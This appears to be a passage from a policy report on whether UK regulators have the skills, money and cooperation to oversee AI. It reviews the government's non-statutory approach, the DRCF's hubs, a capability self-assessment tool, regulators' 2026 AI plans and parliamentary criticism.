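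Most respondents to the government's consultation who answered the question thought that a legal duty to have due regard to the principles would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates. Around a third said that further legal measures would be necessary, and many of these suggested expanding regulators' powers, for instance to investigate AI systems. Some wanted a new AI regulator, an idea the Turing's interviewees had unanimously rejected.

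Nearly a quarter warned that regulators would need more resources to carry out a duty effectively. A small regulator with no AI specialist could meet a duty on paper by writing a short statement on each principle, without getting any better at finding biased models. But a duty might still have helped with the leadership problem that interviewees described, because a regulator's leaders would find it harder to ignore AI if the law required them to consider it.

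The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied that a non-statutory approach gave it "critical adaptability" while it set up the framework. AI was changing quickly, and rules that Parliament passed too early might fit badly and be slow to amend. Some respondents also feared that a rushed duty would disrupt innovation and regulation. The government said it would decide after reviewing regulators' updates and gaps in their powers. It also accepted that every country would eventually need some binding rules on AI, and began to argue for placing them on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models.

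It also argued that regulators were already acting without a duty. The CMA had reviewed the market for foundation models, the large models on which many AI products depend, and the ICO had updated its guidance on fairness in AI. These examples show what a capable regulator can do under existing law, but they are weaker evidence of what other regulators could do, because the CMA and the ICO were among the best prepared to begin with and belonged to the DRCF. The DRCF's four members were pooling resources, according to the Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence*. Most regulators had no such arrangement.

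The government had a reasonable case for delaying a general duty, since it did not yet know which regulators would need one. Its case for spending so little on capacity was weaker. Ministers had said in 2021 that regulators would need to be equipped for AI whichever legal approach the government chose, so uncertainty about the law did not justify waiting. The government also did not need a new act to hire a pooled team.

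Helen Margetts, who co-wrote the Turing report, was still making this argument when a later government was considering an AI bill. In a statement in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*, she called on the government to give regulators the resources to deal with AI and to develop "common capacity and expertise in AI for regulation".

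## Shared tools and regulators' own plans since 2025

Regulators have gained several shared resources since the white paper, but none does everything ARCCH would have done. Some help regulators assess themselves, and others advise companies. The four members of the DRCF are doing the most advanced work on AI tools.

### Measuring capability

*The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* gives regulators a common method for working out what they must be able to do to regulate AI, and where they fall short. It consists of a report, which explains the ideas behind the method, and a spreadsheet that a regulator fills in.

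A regulator can choose from three assessments of increasing detail. The Summary Assessment gives an overview of the whole organisation, which may be all a chief executive wants. The Regulatory Stage Assessment covers the main stages of a regulator's work, and the Regulatory Activity Assessment covers particular activities within them. A head of inspections could use the Regulatory Activity Assessment to examine only their own team's work.

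In 2022 the Turing team sorted readiness into that of individual staff, organisations and the system around them, whereas the newer framework sorts capability by the work that regulators do. Suppose a rail regulator can explain to train companies how its rules apply to AI, but has nobody who could investigate an accident involving an AI signalling system. The 2022 scheme would record a shortage of skills, while the newer framework would show that the shortage is in investigations, so the regulator would know whom to hire or train.

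This approach is probably worse at finding problems between regulators. The FCA and the ICO could each rate themselves highly and still make contradictory demands of the same lender. The tool also relies on staff to judge their own organisation, as the Turing's interviews did. It would be most useful if many regulators completed it and published the results, because outsiders could then see which gaps the regulators share.

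The Department for Business and Trade's voluntary *Core Regulatory Skills Framework* (2026) describes general skills for all UK regulators and is meant to give them a standard language for their work. It could help with the lack of common vocabulary that interviewees complained about in 2022, but it is not specific to AI, and regulators are supposed to combine it with their own technical frameworks.

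### The DRCF's hubs

The DRCF opened its AI and Digital Hub in April 2024 as a one-year pilot. A company with a new product could get free, informal advice on the rules of all four members at once. One startup asked whether its age-checking method complied with data protection law and with online safety law, which Ofcom enforces. Jones (2025), the forum's chief executive, reported in *Regulation isn’t a roadblock* that the hub had helped 20 businesses, most of them at the idea or early development stage.

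The companies that Jones quotes were pleased. One said the advice had sped up its investment process, and another said the hub had raised questions it had not known to ask. But these comments come from companies that chose to apply, and the forum selected them. Twenty businesses is also a small number for a year's work by four large regulators.

In October 2025 the DRCF launched a successor, the Thematic Innovation Hub, which concentrates on one topic at a time, starting with agentic AI. The DRCF asked businesses, academics and civil society groups what regulatory difficulties they saw with agents.

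Despite their names, both hubs have a different purpose from ARCCH, which would have helped regulators understand AI. The hubs help companies understand regulators, so a care regulator that wanted someone to test a provider's software would have had no reason to contact either one. The DRCF did find that the pilot improved its members' understanding of new technology and gave them a chance to experiment together, but this gain in capacity was limited to those four regulators.

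### How the four members use generative AI

The forum's members have also been teaching one another to use AI in their own work. The DRCF (2026) held six sessions on generative AI over twelve months. Staff compared their rules for using it, the instructions they give language models, and their ways of testing the results. One regulator had built a system that searches an index of approved documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model to draw on. This reduces invented answers but does not eliminate them, so staff still have to check the answers.

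The CMA built an AI agent that goes through websites as a customer would and records what happens, looking for possible breaches of consumer law such as drip pricing, in which a shop advertises a low price and adds compulsory fees during checkout. This work has enabled the CMA to open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to a hundred others. Human investigators could have found the same fees, but at fewer shops.

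The FCA's pilot had more mixed results. It tested whether language models could find "sludge", meaning obstacles such as a subscription that is hard to cancel. The models could play different kinds of customer and run many checks quickly. However, they sometimes misread web pages, gave consistent results only with careful instructions, and needed a person to check their findings. Even so, in October 2026 the FCA announced plans to become an "agentic regulator" and automate more of its supervision so that it can intervene sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*.

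Several members have also developed ways to test an AI tool before relying on it. They give the tool a set of questions and source documents, compare its answers with answers prepared in advance, and pass or fail it on criteria such as accuracy. Preparing the questions and answers takes a long time, which is a good reason to share them. The Turing team wanted ARCCH to save small regulators this kind of work. The DRCF says it is happy to discuss its lessons with other regulators, but it runs the sessions for its own members.

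### What ministers asked for

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the sector-regulator approach but changed the emphasis. Its main AI policy was the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford. The plan recommended that the government fund regulators to build their AI capabilities, and that regulators report each year on how they had enabled innovation and growth through AI. In the foreword to the government's reply, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the prime minister called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". Bird & Bird noticed a change in tone from the white paper, which had envisaged regulators using their enforcement powers on AI, to the new plan, which encouraged them to promote it.

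A year later, ministers asked for published plans. The science and business secretaries, Kendall and Kyle (2026), in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, wanted each regulator to set out by May how it would help its sector adopt AI safely. They suggested four steps:

- publish guidance on how existing rules apply to AI
- make sure that approval processes can cope with AI products, including those that change after approval
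- consider whether anonymised or synthetic data could be made available to developers
- create sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, where these would help

Each regulator also had to report every year on its actions and outcomes, with "transparent metrics" and lessons learned. These reports could eventually form a public record of how regulators change.

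The letter dealt less with capacity than the one ministers sent in 2024. None of the four steps in 2026 concerned regulators' own skills, and the letter offered no money. A regulator could answer it fully without revealing whether any of its staff could examine an AI system.

According to DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026), the letter went to 19 regulators in sectors where AI has the most potential. Nine, including the Civil Aviation Authority, the Care Quality Commission and the Pensions Regulator, had not been part of the 2024 exercise. Ofcom and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which ministers had written to in 2024, were not among the 19. The equality commission's absence matters because the plans were supposed to explain how existing rules apply to AI, and equality law is one of the main sets of rules for systems that make decisions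 about people.

### The plans compared

The Bank of England replied first, on 1 April 2026. Two of its deputy governors, Breeden and Woods (2026), described years of existing work, including a survey of AI in finance that the Bank and the FCA run every two years. They said the Bank was not planning a sandbox because most firms at its recent discussions thought the FCA's testing schemes were enough for now. This is a small example of regulators avoiding duplication. The Bank also works with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, to understand how AI agents could affect financial stability. Its supervisors are exploring language models that extract data and answer questions in plain English.

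The Office of Rail and Road's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) is more specific about deadlines, with a target quarter for each of its six actions. The regulator promised a strategy on the safety of digital systems by the end of September 2026 and updated guidance on railway safety law by the end of December. An earlier review had found that the industry was often unaware of existing guidance and standards. The regulator has made AI training mandatory for its staff of over 370 and built a tool that searches large sets of documents for evidence its teams may have overlooked. The tool shows its steps so that staff can check its reasoning.

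The Health Research Authority's *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026) deals more directly with the ability to judge AI. The authority has up to 300 staff in England and coordinates the ethics committees that review health research. These committees gave final opinions on 3,990 studies in 2025. If a study uses AI to pick out patients for a trial, for example, reviewers have to understand the AI well enough to question the researchers. The authority plans to collect feedback on AI applications from staff and committee members and use it to improve training over the next two years. Its stated measures of success include less duplication for researchers and satisfied volunteers, neither of which would show whether reviewers had become better at spotting a flawed AI study.

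The Legal Services Board, which oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers, was the most open about its difficulties. According to the Law Gazette, the board wrote in its plan, published in June, that limited funding, a lack of specialists and poor coordination with regulators in other sectors were holding regulators back. The Turing team had listed the same three obstacles in 2022. The board asked the government for several years of continuous support. Dino (2026), in *UK Legal Services Board unveils AI plan for 2026-27*, says this would help regulators invest in sandboxes, standards testing and work with other regulators.

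| Regulator | Skills | Money | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | AI assistants for staff; trials of language models in supervision | No figure | FCA, DRCF, AI Security Institute and international bodies |
| Office of Rail and Road | Mandatory AI training; its own document tool | No figure | Mainly rail bodies, National Highways and the transport department |
| Health Research Authority | Training for people who review AI research | No figure | Medicines regulator and other health bodies across the UK |
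| Legal Services Board | Reports a shortage of specialists | Asks for support over several years | A forum of legal regulators and technology firms; wants better links with other sectors |

The board has an obvious interest in asking for money, but its budget supports its case, and a regulator of its size needs some way to borrow expertise. The New Law Journal's *Legal Services Board sets out plans for year* (2026) puts the budget at £5.8 million for 2026–27. The CMA's data and technology unit has 80 people, according to Bird & Bird. If each cost £75,000 a year, the unit would cost £6 million, more than the board's entire budget.

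In their plans, regulators mostly cooperate within their own sectors. The Health Research Authority works with other health bodies, and the rail regulator works with the rail industry. This makes sense for most of their work, but it will not help much with a problem that appears in several sectors at once, such as the faulty identity-checking software in the earlier example. None of the first three regulators in the table mentions the self-assessment tool in its plan, so there is little sign so far that it has become a common way to assess regulators.

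The ICO (2026) listed a code of practice on AI and guidance on AI agents among its priorities for 2026/27, and promised a fuller work plan in a new AI strategy "in the coming months".

### Evidence to Parliament

Witnesses gave Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights a less favourable account of regulators' capacity in October 2025. In the transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that the UK regulated AI "only incidentally and not well". He said that regulators lacked resources and powers, and that employment, recruitment and large parts of the public sector had no regulator. Even where a regulator exists, its remit may not cover AI. Education regulators, for example, have no explicit responsibility for the technology that schools use. Sarah Kiden, a researcher at the University of Southampton, doubted that sector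 regulators had the skills they needed.

No regulator has recruitment as its sector, but data protection and equality law still apply to it. The ICO audited companies that make AI recruitment tools and found that some tools let employers filter candidates by protected characteristics. According to Bird & Bird, it made about 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them. So a capable cross-sector regulator can partly make up for the lack of a sector regulator. But the audits were voluntary, and the ICO cannot deal with every unfair hiring decision through data protection law.

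In February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Ofcom, the ICO and the equality commission. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that at least 13 regulators had remits relating to AI, and that regulators told the committee they needed more funding and closer cooperation.

The government has responded that AI is already regulated. Baroness Lloyd told Parliament in November 2025 that regulators could tailor their approach to rapid changes in the technology. She also pointed to sandboxes and to a proposed AI Growth Lab, in which regulators would work together. A version of the lab for legal services followed in 2026. The Legal Services Board called it an "advisory sandbox" that gives companies more confidence without changing any legal requirements. It should get regulators to discuss real products with one another, but it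 does not address the complaint about funding or help people whose problems fall outside every regulator's remit.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI, so some people harmed by AI would have no way to get redress. The committee called for an AI bill. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, argued for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers.

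The Turing's interviewees had not wanted a new body with a broad remit, which would go well beyond a shared hub. Such a body could deal with uses of AI that no regulator now covers, which ARCCH could not have done. But it would face the same recruitment problem as existing regulators, and the medicines and aviation regulators would still need people who understood AI in their own fields.

### New money and a possible host

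Public money for AI expertise has gone mainly to security. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) included another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, twelve times the fund for regulators announced in 2024. The security package also funded work on biological threats and cyber defence, but it included no general fund for regulators' capacity. Regulators can still benefit indirectly, as the Bank of England does when it works with the AI Security Institute. But the institute's expertise is in the most advanced models, and regulators are more likely to need help with ordinary recruitment or lending software.

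The Regulatory Innovation Office, which tries to remove regulatory barriers to new technology, comes closest to ARCCH in reach. In its first year it worked with over 40 regulators, compared with the DRCF's four members. It has paid for AI tools to help the medicines regulator's experts make decisions faster. But the office is part of government, an arrangement that interviewees for the 2022 report disliked, and its main purpose is to speed up innovation. It might be less useful to a regulator that wanted to learn how to investigate a harmful system.

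An independent hub would still need a host, and the Turing is a less obvious choice than it was. Its public policy programme was active in early 2025, when the institute publicised its work with children on AI education before an international summit in Paris. Ministers have since pressed the institute to concentrate on defence. Researchers at Oxford now share some of the programme's interests. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* describes a research group that studies how ready regulators are for AI and what capacity they need. The group's members include Cosmina Dorobantu, a co-author of the 2022 report and co-director of the Turing programme. The group could continue the research, but training staff and lending specialists to dozens of regulators would be a much bigger job.
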